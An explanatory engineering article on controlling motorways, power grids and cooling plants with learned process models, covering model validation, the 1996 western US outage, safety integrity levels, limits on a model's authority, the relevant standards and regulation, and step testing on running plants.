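# Controlling traffic, power and other infrastructure with approximate learned models

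## What a process model does in a control loop, and what validating one means

Automatic control keeps motorways, power networks, water systems and the cooling of large buildings running. A computer reads sensors, adjusts signals, valves or generators, and reads the sensors again. Control engineers use the word "plant" for the physical system they want to influence, whether it is a boiler or a motorway. To choose a good adjustment, the controller needs some idea of how the plant will respond. A process model is a mathematical description that predicts this response. Engineers can derive a process model of an electric motor from physics and check it on a test bench. They can only partly check a model of a power network this way, and they have no test bench for a city's drivers.

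A learned model is any process model whose form or parameters are fitted to measurements, from a linear regression to a neural network (a flexible function with many adjustable parameters). Wu (2020), in *Machine Learning in Model Predictive Control, Operational Safety and Cybersecurity*, notes that industrial process control has traditionally relied on models fitted to data, usually linear ones, and has used models based on physical first principles only in certain cases, such as control loops on which profit depends heavily. Neural networks can represent more complicated behaviour than linear models, but their errors are harder to foresee. An engineer who wants to control infrastructure with such a model has to know how large its errors can be before they cause harm, and an assessor has to decide what evidence would establish that.

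### A feedback loop on a motorway ramp

In ramp metering, for example, a traffic light on the slip road lets vehicles onto the motorway a few at a time. Airaldi (2026), in *Model-based reinforcement learning for predictive control and optimisation*, describes the task as regulating this inflow to prevent both congestion on the motorway and a long queue on the ramp.

Detectors in the road supply the measurement, for instance the share of time a vehicle covers the detector. The controller compares that figure with a target and computes a new inflow. The traffic light is the actuator, the device that carries out the decision, and the motorway and its ramp are the plant. Disturbances are influences on the traffic that the controller doesn't cause, such as the evening peak, rain or a stalled lorry.

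Suppose the target is 20 per cent, the detector reads 25, and the rule is to cut the inflow by 60 vehicles an hour for each percentage point of excess. The controller lowers the inflow from 900 to 600 vehicles an hour and measures again a minute later. If the traffic responds only half as strongly as the designer expected, the next reading is still too high and the controller cuts further. This repeated measuring and correcting is called feedback, and it lets the loop tolerate model error up to a point. Although the rule contains no explicit prediction, whoever chose the figure of 60 relied on a process model, even if only a rough belief about how much holding back each vehicle eases the traffic.

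### Four places for a learned model

A learned model can enter such a loop as a forecaster of an input that the controller does not influence, such as the number of cars that will reach the ramp in the next 15 minutes. A wrong forecast affects the loop much like any other disturbance. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, point out that the usual graph-based traffic forecasters predict future traffic from past traffic, without taking candidate signal settings as an input. These forecasters therefore cannot be used to compare two signal plans.

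Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly optimises a sequence of future actions on a process model, applies the first action, takes new measurements and starts again. The controller compares possible actions, so the model has to predict what would happen under each one. Nguyen and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a network, to make these predictions for traffic signals.

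A learned model can also stand in for the plant as a simulator. In reinforcement learning, a program improves a policy, a rule for choosing actions from the observed state, by trial and error, and few operators would allow those trials on a live road. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains its signal policy on a learned "world model" of the streets. The model has no part in the running control loop, but its errors are built into the trained policy. Engineers also use learned simulators to test controllers. *CAPE* (2026) ran five types of vehicle controller on three learned models of a vehicle. The choice of model mattered less for the plain feedback controllers, which do not optimise over predictions. For the predictive controllers, *CAPE* used the same learned model as both the simulator and the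 controller's internal model, so the results compare the controllers with each other but do not measure how any of them would steer a real car.

Finally, the learned component can be the policy. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) describes such controllers for power grids. A neural network maps the measured state directly to an action, so no optimisation is needed at run time. The drawback is that standard training only penalises violations of line and voltage limits, to encourage the policy to avoid them, rather than representing those limits explicitly.

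These choices can be combined freely. According to *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025), essentially any component of an MPC controller can be learned from data, including its cost function and constraints. Saying only that a system "uses a learned model" is therefore too vague to assess.

### One cycle of model predictive control

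In the general form that Drgoňa and colleagues give, the controller minimises

J = ℓ(x̂₀, u₀) + ℓ(x̂₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x̂_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + E(x̂_N)

subject to x̂_{i+1} = f̂(x̂_i, u_i), where x̂₀ is the state just measured. Here u_i is the action at step i, x̂_i the predicted state, f̂ the process model, ℓ the cost of one step, E a cost on the final state and N the number of steps ahead, the prediction horizon. States and actions must also stay within set limits.

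Nguyen and colleagues' system gives the symbols a concrete meaning. It runs in a simulation of 21 signalled junctions in Ingolstadt and makes a decision every 10 seconds, as follows.

1. The controller reads queues, waiting times and vehicle counts on the lanes at each stop line, and the number of stopped vehicles in zones further back.
2. It starts from a provisional plan, which names a green phase for every junction in each of the next three intervals and holds the last one for three more. The plan thus covers 60 seconds.
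3. The learned model predicts the traffic 10 seconds ahead under this plan, takes its own output as the new starting point, and continues to the end of the minute.
4. The controller adds up the predicted queues and waiting times. The total is the cost of the plan.
5. It revises the plan one junction at a time and keeps a revision only if the predicted total falls by enough.
6. It applies the first phase at each junction, discards the rest, and begins again 10 seconds later with fresh measurements.

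Step 5 takes a shortcut because no computer can score every joint plan in 10 seconds. Even if each junction had only two phases to choose from, three decisions at each of 21 junctions would allow 2⁶³ joint plans, about nine billion billion. In the faster of two computing modes, the shortcut took 6.5 seconds on average and 8.9 at worst. The simulations used the slower mode, which averaged 11.1 seconds, longer than the 10-second interval, but this delay did not affect the simulated traffic.

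Optimising on a model gives guarantees about what happens in the model, which may not hold in the real system. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their search never returns a plan with a higher predicted cost than the plan it started from, but they add that this does not establish any improvement in actual traffic. Drgoňa and colleagues make a similar point about MPC in general. They write that it can guarantee stability and keep the system within its limits if it has a perfect model, a feasible starting point and a suitable cost function. If the model is imperfect, the designer has to allow for its error in some other way.

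### Systematic error, random variation and random algorithms

Model error is the difference between what the model predicts and what the plant does. Part of it is usually systematic, meaning the model errs in the same direction under the same conditions because it leaves something out or has a wrong parameter. The rest is random variation between occasions with the same model inputs. For example, a driver may be slow to move off on one occasion but not on another.

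Systematic and random errors grow differently over a prediction horizon. If a model predicts a queue in six 10-second steps and misses one arriving vehicle at every step, its prediction is six vehicles short after a minute. If the error at each step instead averages zero with a standard deviation of one vehicle, and the steps are independent, the errors partly cancel and the typical error after a minute is √6, or about 2.4 vehicles. New measurements remove the accumulated error at the start of each MPC cycle, but the same systematic error affects the next plan.

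Some process models output probabilities to describe the scatter in outcomes. A Gaussian process, a common choice in learning-based control, predicts a mean and a variance instead of a single number. Its calculation is deterministic, so the same data and input always give the same mean and variance.

An algorithm can act at random even if its model doesn't output probabilities. The Ingolstadt controller's learned model outputs single numbers, but its search for better plans draws candidates at random. Two runs from the same measurements could therefore end in different plans, unless the operator fixes the seed of the random number generator, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their evaluation. The distinction matters to an assessor because a fixed seed removes the difficulty that random search adds to replaying an incident, but it doesn't correct a model whose probabilities are badly wrong.

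### Validation, calibration and verification

A model is validated when someone has compared it with the plant and found it accurate enough for a stated use over a stated range of conditions. Calling a model validated means little without stating both the use and the range. For example, a model may predict the average traffic delay on a working day well enough for planning a new road but still be useless for deciding which light to turn green next.

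Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output agrees with measurements. It has to come before validation and cannot replace it, because a model with enough free parameters will agree with the data used to set them. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved definitions of model validation and model verification for the national grid in its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). Model validation means comparing simulation results with measurements to assess how closely they match. Model verification means confirming, from design and settings documentation, that the model's structure and parameter values represent the equipment. Verifying a controller, by contrast, means checking that it meets its specification. The official definition of validation sets no pass mark, so the tolerance has to come from the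 model's intended use.

A model inside an MPC loop is useful if it can tell good actions from bad ones, and ordinary prediction accuracy is an unreliable guide to whether it can. Nguyen and colleagues replaced their learned model with each of two conventional traffic-flow models, calibrated on the training data, and kept the same measurements, objective and planner. Average travel time rose by 31 and 34 per cent in nine paired runs on the Ingolstadt network, but by only about three seconds on a regular grid of streets. The conventional models were more accurate than the learned model at predicting the number of vehicles stopped behind the measured lanes. But one of them predicted the same number under every candidate phase in more than half of the test situations, so the planner had little basis for choosing a phase that would clear those vehicles. The researchers also simulated each possible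 phase at a junction to check which model picked the best one. At junctions with mostly short lanes, the learned model did so in 74 per cent of 93 situations, and each conventional model in 60 per cent. Over all 150 situations, the difference was too uncertain to show which model was better.

The range of conditions matters as much. The same learned model had larger errors on lanes affected by an incident. Nguyen and colleagues trained it separately for each network, mostly on traffic under one existing control rule, and it does not adapt while running. They made all their comparisons against a traffic simulator, so the results support using the model on the simulator, but apply to the streets of Ingolstadt only to the extent that the simulator resembles them.

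### Why validated models are often missing

Traffic is hard to model partly because drivers change their routes when they hear of a blockage, and they do not all react alike. Conventional flow models need to know the capacity and the share of vehicles turning each way at each junction. A crash changes both, so someone must work out new parameters for every incident. Much of the traffic state is also unmeasured. On the Ingolstadt network, 154 of the 158 lanes at stop lines are shorter than the detectors' 200-metre range, and well over half of the queued length was in the zones further back, where it is not yet known which lane a vehicle will take.

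Engineers understand the lines and transformers in a power network well, but they understand the equipment connected to them much less well. The load is the sum of millions of appliances whose mix changes with the weather and the hour. According to slides from the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI, 2013), which promotes precisely timed grid measurements, engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events accurately, but such models predict future response "only in principle, and not in detail".

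Solar farms, wind farms and batteries are also hard to model because they connect through inverters, electronic converters whose response to a disturbance depends on software. Chen and colleagues note that manufacturers often treat the internal control loops as trade secrets. FERC describes units that track the grid within milliseconds but cut their output or disconnect during a disturbance because nobody configured them to support the grid. The methods in the older US modelling standards left most of an inverter-based resource's parameters unverified, according to the *Implementation Plan* (2025) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the standards that FERC approves.

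### The outage of 10 August 1996

The August 1996 failure of the western grid has shaped thinking about grid models more than most power failures. It began when a 500-kilovolt line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and flashed over. Five minutes later, two smaller lines were also out, one from a relay failure and the other from contact with a tree, and generators at the McNary dam began to trip. Power began swinging between regions about once every four seconds. Just over a minute after that, the main link to California opened and the grid broke into four islands. The failure cut off 30,390 megawatts of load and affected 7.49 million customers.

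Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage*, fed the recorded sequence of events into the standard model of the western grid, a database assembled from data supplied by individual utilities. The simulated grid remained stable. Its oscillations died away, its voltages did not decline, and its frequency dip after the McNary trips was only 60 per cent of the recorded one. In the recordings, the damping of the oscillations was near zero at first and −7.62 per cent at the end, when each swing was about 1.6 times the size of the one before. The model erred systematically on the dangerous side, so planners who relied on it would have judged the situation stable.

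Kosterev and colleagues then changed five things. They modelled the high-voltage direct-current line to California in detail, with four converter terminals instead of two. They added the automatic signals for three large hydroelectric stations to raise output, and the voltage controls of the stations on the lower Columbia river. They stopped the simulated steam turbines from responding instantly to falling frequency, since real boilers may take minutes. The simulation was still more stable than the grid had been, so they replaced the simple textbook model of the loads with a mixture that included motors for air conditioning and irrigation. The model then fitted, with a final damping of −6.35 per cent. Its oscillation frequency was within about 7 per cent of the recording at each stage.

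The first four changes correspond to equipment and operating practice that engineers could check independently. The change to the loads is less well supported, because it was made to improve the fit, and the fit was judged against the same afternoon that had guided the tuning. In the terms above, that change is calibration, though it has a plausible physical explanation. The utilities nevertheless used the revised model on an interim basis to set limits on power transfers, which seems reasonable because the alternative was a model known to be wrong.

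*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that the western grid's coordinating body introduced baseline performance tests for power stations and required updates every five years. Under the national standards that FERC approved in February 2026, planning coordinators must compare their system models with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 calendar months, for both steady power flows and the response to a disturbance. Owners of generating stations must supply models that they have verified and validated. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025), written for the draft of that rule, gives a maximum of ten years between validations, or less if the equipment changes.

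The rule requires owners to verify protective functions and limiters against documents but not to validate them against measurements, even though the same NERC document lists insufficient modelling of protection as a factor in the widespread disconnection of inverter-based resources during the disturbances at Odessa, Texas. According to a timetable published by NAES, a service company for power stations, owners do not have to supply the models until April 2029.

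Conventional infrastructure control also relies on imperfect models, some with errors that nobody discovers until something goes wrong. A learned model can compete with these without being perfect, but it needs a stated use, a stated range and a measured error. Many conventional models have lacked at least one of the three.

### Hazards, safety functions and failure rates

Whether model error can lead to harm depends on what the controller is able to do. Functional safety, the engineering discipline that deals with this, uses the following terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as green lights for two crossing streams of traffic. A safety function is an action that keeps the plant in a safe state, or returns it to one, with respect to a particular hazard; for example, a monitor switches a junction to flashing amber when it detects conflicting greens. A failure is dangerous if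 it could lead to harm, as when the monitor no longer responds. Switching to amber without cause is a nuisance but counts as a safe failure. The dangerous failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour.

The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by the reliability they require. For functions that operate continuously, or that the plant calls on more than once a year, the bands are these:

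| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

A separate scale, in failures per demand, applies to functions the plant needs less often. A SIL always belongs to a safety function, not to a neural network that the function depends on. In the Ingolstadt simulation, the planner could choose only among the phases of the installed signal program, none of which gives green to conflicting movements, and the system inserted a yellow interval at every change. A bad prediction could therefore delay drivers, but it could not give conflicting movements green at the same time unless something outside the model also failed.

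Research on learned controllers often uses the word "safety" more loosely. *Safe Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2025) uses it in the engineering sense of operation without hazardous conditions, damage or harm, but Airaldi uses it to mean that a policy satisfies given constraints, usually on the state of the plant. In *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, the safety constraints for a junction include an average queue of at most 50 vehicles and an expected longest wait of at most 120 seconds, and the reported safety score is 95.2 per cent. These constraints are limits on the quality of service. An assessor cannot convert the score into a dangerous failure rate, because it is neither tied to a hazard nor expressed per hour of operation.

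## Deciding how much authority the learned model may have

An engineer can limit the harm from model error, even before knowing how large the error will be, by deciding what the model's output may change. This decision comes first because it determines how accurate the model must be and how much evidence an assessor should require. A cooling model that can only move a temperature target by two degrees needs much less evidence than one that can stop the pumps.

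### Four levels of authority

A component's authority is the range of effects it can have on the plant without approval from a person or another device. Most designs fit one of four levels.

At the lowest level of authority, the model gives advice and an operator decides. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load and works roughly at this level. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools in current use. One forecasts storage charge levels and the demand of large flexible loads, and the other flags anomalies in market prices. It lists recommendations to control-room staff during critical moments as a future role.

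The next level lets the model choose set-points, or targets, within a band. For example, the model might choose a chilled-water temperature between 7 and 12 °C, and a conventional controller would move the valves to reach it. Something outside the model has to enforce the band. Every value in the band must be acceptable, and so must every sequence of values. The rate of change therefore needs a limit too, because swinging from one end of the band to the other each minute can upset a plant that tolerates either end.

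With direct actuation, the model's output goes straight to the valve, traffic light or inverter, while separate protection stays in place. At the highest level of authority, the model performs the safety function itself, and there may be no other protection if it fails.

The model's nominal level of authority can overstate how much control people have. A model is only advising if the operator has the time and information to reject its recommendations. An operator who receives forty recommendations an hour, with ten seconds for each, will approve nearly all of them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies, warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it. It suggests training them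 to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses.

Alarms raise a similar problem. Suppose a model checks a pump every minute and wrongly reports a fault in one check out of a thousand. It will raise about 526 false alarms a year. If the pump develops five real faults that year and the model catches them all, only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and operators will learn to ignore them. CISA therefore advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with the base rate of real events.

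Forecasts can also have more authority than they seem to. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, lists forecast errors that leave a grid short of reserves among the operational risks of AI. If a forecast automatically determines how many generators stay on standby, it is acting as a set-point, and the engineer should treat it as one.

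### A procedure for choosing the level

The engineer can work through the following steps with the people who operate the plant.

1. List the plant's hazards, and every way in which the learned component could contribute to each. Include outputs that arrive late, freeze at an old value or never arrive.
2. Ask how bad the worst action is. This is the most harmful output that the interface will accept, held for as long as nothing intervenes. It may be far worse than anything the model did in tests.
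3. Ask how fast harm follows, and compare that with the time needed to notice the problem, decide and act.
4. Ask whether the action is reversible, and how long the plant takes to recover.
5. Ask whether protection exists that does not depend on the model, covers this particular hazard and acts quickly enough.

For the third step, suppose a server hall runs at 24 °C and its equipment is at risk above 36 °C. If cooling stops, the temperature rises by half a degree a minute and reaches 36 °C after 24 minutes. An alarm set at 28 °C sounds after eight minutes and leaves an operator sixteen minutes to respond, so a person can be part of the protection. A short circuit on a transmission line has to be cut off in about a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to respond.

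The fifth step is the easiest to get wrong. A limit check that reads the same faulty thermometer as the model will not detect the resulting error. An independent check needs its own sensors and logic, and ideally its own power supply.

The answers suggest a level of authority. If no permitted action can cause harm, the model can choose set-points within a band, and the safety argument depends on that band. If some actions could cause harm but independent protection would stop them in time, letting the model control equipment directly is defensible. If there is no such protection, the learned controller is performing a safety function, even if the design documents don't call it one. The engineer must then narrow the band, add protection, limit the model to giving advice, or justify the model as a safety function. The hazard with the worst answers determines the level for the whole component.

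Under IEC 61508, designers may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 1, for a control system that has not been developed and assessed as a safety-related system. If the tolerable rate for a harmful event is 10⁻⁷ per hour, independent protection must stop at least 99 of every 100 dangerous failures of such a system. Even the claim of 10⁻⁵ needs supporting evidence, whether or not the controller is learned.

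Stewart and colleagues similarly rank grid applications by the consequences if someone manipulates the AI's inputs, skews its training or tampers with the model. Their criteria include the size and duration of an outage, the danger to life and the operators' ability to reason about the system. They rate predictive maintenance lowest, fault location moderate to high, and autonomous grid control highest. They caution that a use rated moderate at one utility may deserve a high rating at another, depending on how each utility connects the AI to its operations. Ranking the actions the AI may take, as in the procedure above, avoids some of that ambiguity.

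### Four worked cases

The times in this table are rough figures for typical installations, and a real assessment would replace them with figures for the plant.

| | Cooling set-points | Motorway speed limits | Voltage control | Protective relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | Warmest permitted target on a hot day | A higher limit just before a queue, or a sharp drop between two signs | Many inverters push the voltage the same way | No trip during a short circuit, or a trip without one |
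| Time to harm | Minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | About a tenth of a second |
| Reversible? | Yes, until equipment overheats | The sign is, a collision is not | Usually, until equipment fails or disconnects | Fault damage is not, and a false trip may spread |
| Independent protection | High-temperature cut-out with its own sensor | Rules in the sign controller, but nothing that stops a collision | Voltage relays and the inverters' own trips | Back-up relays, which are slower and cut off a wider area |
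| Suitable level | Set-points within a band | Set-points within a band | Set-points within a band, with direct actuation only after further study | Advice on settings, with the safety function only as an exception |

For cooling, safety depends more on checking the band of settings the model may choose from than on checking the model. Engineers can hold the plant at each end of the band under full load, switch between the ends as fast as the rate limit allows, and test the cut-out. They can't schedule a test during a record heatwave, so they have to extrapolate from measured conditions and add a margin. If the hall stays cool enough in all these tests and calculations, a bad model can waste electricity but can't overheat the equipment.

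Giving a model authority over speed limits requires evidence about both the signs and the drivers. Engineers can get complete evidence about the signs. Ten gantries with four possible limits each allow 1,048,576 displays, but a rule that neighbouring gantries may not differ by more than one step involves only 16 pairs of values, and a programmer can check them all without knowing anything about the model. Drivers may brake hard or ignore the signs, so the road authority also needs speed and collision records from a limited trial, and a separate queue detector that overrides the model. Because collisions are rare, it will take a long time to detect an increase or decrease in them.

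In voltage control, the main concern is that many devices may act together. Stewart and colleagues name synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage as an operational risk. A successful test on one inverter therefore reveals little about a thousand inverters that follow the same model. The utility needs to simulate the whole network, including lost communications and inverters that disconnect, using a network model that engineers have compared with recorded disturbances. An inverter that trips protects itself, but when many trip at once, as in the disturbances at Odessa, the grid loses the power they were supplying. Standard training only discourages a learned policy from breaking voltage limits, as Chen and colleagues pointed out, so something outside the policy has to enforce them.

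A protective relay detects a short circuit and opens a circuit breaker. Neither opening the breaker nor leaving it closed is always safe, since a missed trip can start a fire and a false one can black out a region. According to Stewart and colleagues, wrong decisions by AI in protective relaying could lead to cascading outages. An assessor would need separate probabilities of missed and false trips for each type of fault, at the reliability that the relay's safety integrity level (SIL) requires. A learned tool that only suggests relay settings needs much less evidence, provided a protection engineer checks each suggestion with conventional calculations.

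### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508 does not forbid AI, although people sometimes say it does. The software part of its 2010 edition grades design techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). The entry that names AI concerns its use for correcting faults. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this use at SIL 1, and grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. A designer can still use a "not recommended" technique by justifying it during safety planning and agreeing the justification with the assessor. The entry does not cover process models fitted to data.

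ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, fills part of this gap. It is a technical report, so it offers information but imposes no requirements. It acknowledges that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions.

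Its introduction states that an AI model can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets functional safety requirements if a known scientific relationship links the function's inputs and outputs. Without such a relationship, they will find this hard to show. There is usually no such relationship for a learned model of drivers' route choices or of a city's electrical load.

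The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition of a report, classifies AI by its technology and by its use, which has six levels. The illustrative examples in the last column do not come from the standard.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A learned protective relay |
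| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A diagnostic that reports on a relay's health |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates trip logic |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps to design an operator's display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A controller that makes trips more or less frequent |
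| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect | A monthly energy report |

The technology falls into one of three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review Class I technology. They are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can demonstrate the properties that safety requires. No such methods are known for Class III. Deep neural networks are more likely to be in Class II or III, although the ordinary program libraries that run them can be in Class I. A regression with three coefficients might be in Class I if engineers can review it like any other formula.

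The scheme provides no way to justify Class III technology at usage levels A1 to C. Most learned controllers with set-point or actuation authority will be at level C, because their behaviour affects how often the plant's protection has to act. They therefore need at least a Class II argument, even though they perform no safety function. At level C, a model may learn only offline, during development. A model may keep learning in service only at level D, so the scheme rules out a controller that retrains itself while moving set-points, unless its owner can show that it has no effect on protection.

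ISO and IEC are now developing a technical specification, TS 22440, from the report. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for part 1, describes requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and part 3 gives examples of application, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. BSI reports that specialists in AI and in functional safety are drafting the series in a joint working group. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project records show that part 1 was registered as a project in May 2024 and that the comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A supplier who claims to follow TS 22440 based on a draft is relying on text that may still change.

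### Guidance for infrastructure operators

The voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners applies to operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If owners use AI, the agencies recommend limiting its active control of equipment without a human in the loop and setting thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI systems. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI needs no standing connection into it. This works well when the model only gives advice, but a model that has to change set-points needs a connection into the network, which the owner has to secure.

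The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can fabricate plausible but false information. They are more open to small predictive models. Their list of established and potential uses includes lightweight, pre-trained models in local controllers, for tasks such as detecting anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state, which comes close to a safety function.

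Some control actions happen too fast for a human in the loop to help. The agencies warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. The relay and the faster forms of voltage control therefore need automatic safeguards, and people contribute by deciding beforehand what the AI may do.

For the North American grid, NERC published a white paper in November 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*. Texas RE (2026), one of NERC's regional entities, gave a talk on the subject in March 2026, with examples from grid operations and ways to reduce the risks. Neither is a reliability standard, so neither is binding on grid operators. Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the electric sector had no widespread regulation of AI, and they expected standards to lag behind its adoption. A utility that puts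 a learned model in a control loop therefore has to set most of the limits itself, within the general reliability and cybersecurity rules.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For these infrastructure uses, providers assess their own compliance and do not need an outside body to certify it.

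Much depends on what counts as a safety component. The 2024 text defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. An optimiser with no safety function could meet the second condition. But a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems for monitoring water pressure. A controller that runs the plant from minute to minute fits that description poorly.

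A learned protective relay on a public grid would be a safety component on either reading. A model that sets motorway speed limits probably qualifies too, since a wrong limit can endanger drivers and the signs exist partly to protect them. Voltage control is less clear. Cooling an ordinary office falls outside the listed sectors, but cooling a large data centre might count as part of critical digital infrastructure. The definition doesn't settle whether an owner may consider independent protection when judging if a failure would endanger anyone. An owner who argues that such protection would keep people safe should record the argument with the results of the protection tests.

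The high-risk duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Infrastructure often lasts for decades, so a controller whose design starts now may well enter service under these duties.

### Should AI stay out of safety functions?

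Engineers often advise keeping AI out of safety functions entirely. The best reason is that a safety function has to work in the conditions for which data are scarcest. A particular kind of fault may occur at a relay once in several years, while the relay's sensors record normal operation every second. ISO/IEC warn that continued learning from common observations can shift a function away from rare but real behaviour. A learned function also often has no specification written in advance, so the assessor has no clear standard for a correct answer. And if control and protection use the same data or the same model, one error can make both fail.

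The advice is sound for hazards that conventional protection already covers, but it can create false confidence, because AI outside the safety function still affects safety. Suppose a cut-out fails once in every thousand times it is needed. If it is needed once a year, it fails to stop a dangerous event about once in a thousand years. If a learned controller saves energy by running closer to the limit, and the cut-out is then needed once a week, it fails about once in 19 years, even though the cut-out itself has not changed. An engineer who follows the advice still has to limit how often the controller may trigger the protection, and count the trips in service.

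The advice also has a drawback where conventional protection misses a hazard. A broken power line lying on dry ground may draw too little current for an ordinary relay to detect, but still start a fire. Stewart and colleagues rated the consequences of doing without AI as well as those of using it. They rated the consequences of doing without it as high for fault detection but only moderate for autonomous grid control. Autonomous grid control also had the worst rating of all when AI was used. These ratings are the judgements of four researchers, not accident statistics, but they suggest that exceptions are easier to justify for detecting hazards than for controlling the plant.

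Suppose conventional relays catch 80 of every 100 fallen lines and a learned detector catches half of the rest, reducing the number missed from 20 to 10. This holds only if the detector can add a trip but never block one, and if the conventional relays stay unchanged. Extra trips must also be tolerable. Mistakenly disconnecting a rural line for an hour may be acceptable on a dry, windy day, but the same mistake on a main transmission line may not be. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition places AI at usage level C rather than A1 if it clearly adds risk reduction and its failure is not critical to reaching an acceptable level of risk. The owner then does not count the detector's risk reduction in the safety calculation, so the detector does not have to meet a safety integrity level (SIL).

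A harder exception arises when the plant would not be safe enough without the learned function. The car industry faces this with cameras that have to recognise pedestrians, a task nobody can fully specify as conventional rules. ISO (2024) responded with PAS 8800, which covers applying ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, to AI systems. Infrastructure owners rarely need a learned safety function, because they can usually measure a dangerous voltage, temperature or pressure directly. If they do need one, they have to treat the model as a safety function and show that it fails dangerously no more often than its SIL allows. A good record in normal operation would be little evidence of this unless it included enough of the rare events the function is meant to handle.

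## Collecting data and fitting a model while the plant keeps running

To fit a process model, an engineer needs records of how the plant responded when its inputs changed, but few owners will shut down a cooling plant or a motorway to collect them. For about fifty years, engineers in the process industries have instead made small, deliberate changes to a running plant's inputs and fitted a simple model to the response.

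### Step tests in the process industries

MPC began in oil refineries and power stations, where its developers fitted their models to data instead of deriving them from physics and chemistry. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) explains that accurate physical models are affordable in aerospace, but process units differ so much from one another that deriving a model for each is hard to justify economically. Their behaviour also drifts as catalysts age and operating conditions change.

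In a step test, the engineer takes one input out of automatic control, moves it by a fixed amount, holds it there and records the outputs until they settle. Suppose that raising a fan's speed by 10 percentage points cools the air by 0.2 °C after one minute, 0.5 °C after two, 0.8 °C after three and 1.0 °C from the fourth minute on. Those four numbers are a process model that can be used to predict the effect of other speed changes. If the controller raises the speed by 10 points now and lowers it by 5 points two minutes later, the air will be 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 °C cooler after four minutes.

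Engineers at Shell, who first applied their version of MPC in 1973, used a model of this form:

y(k) = s₁Δu(k−1) + s₂Δu(k−2) + … + s_{N−1}Δu(k−N+1) + s_N u(k−N)

Here y is the output, u the input, Δu a change in the input, and s₁ to s_N the measured step response. Adding up responses in this way assumes that the plant is linear, so that doubling a change in the input doubles its effect, and that every response eventually settles. Real plants don't fully meet these assumptions. Qin and Badgwell describe an early application to a steam generator whose response time varied inversely with its load. The engineers handled this by changing the interval between control actions.

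Engineers usually step an input up and down repeatedly, because the effect of a single step is easily confused with that of a disturbance arriving at the same moment. According to slides by Qin and Badgwell, most commercial products used several steps or a signal resembling a pseudo-random binary sequence, which switches an input between two levels at irregular, planned times. Most then fitted a step response, an impulse response or an ARX model, which predicts the next output from past outputs as well as past inputs.

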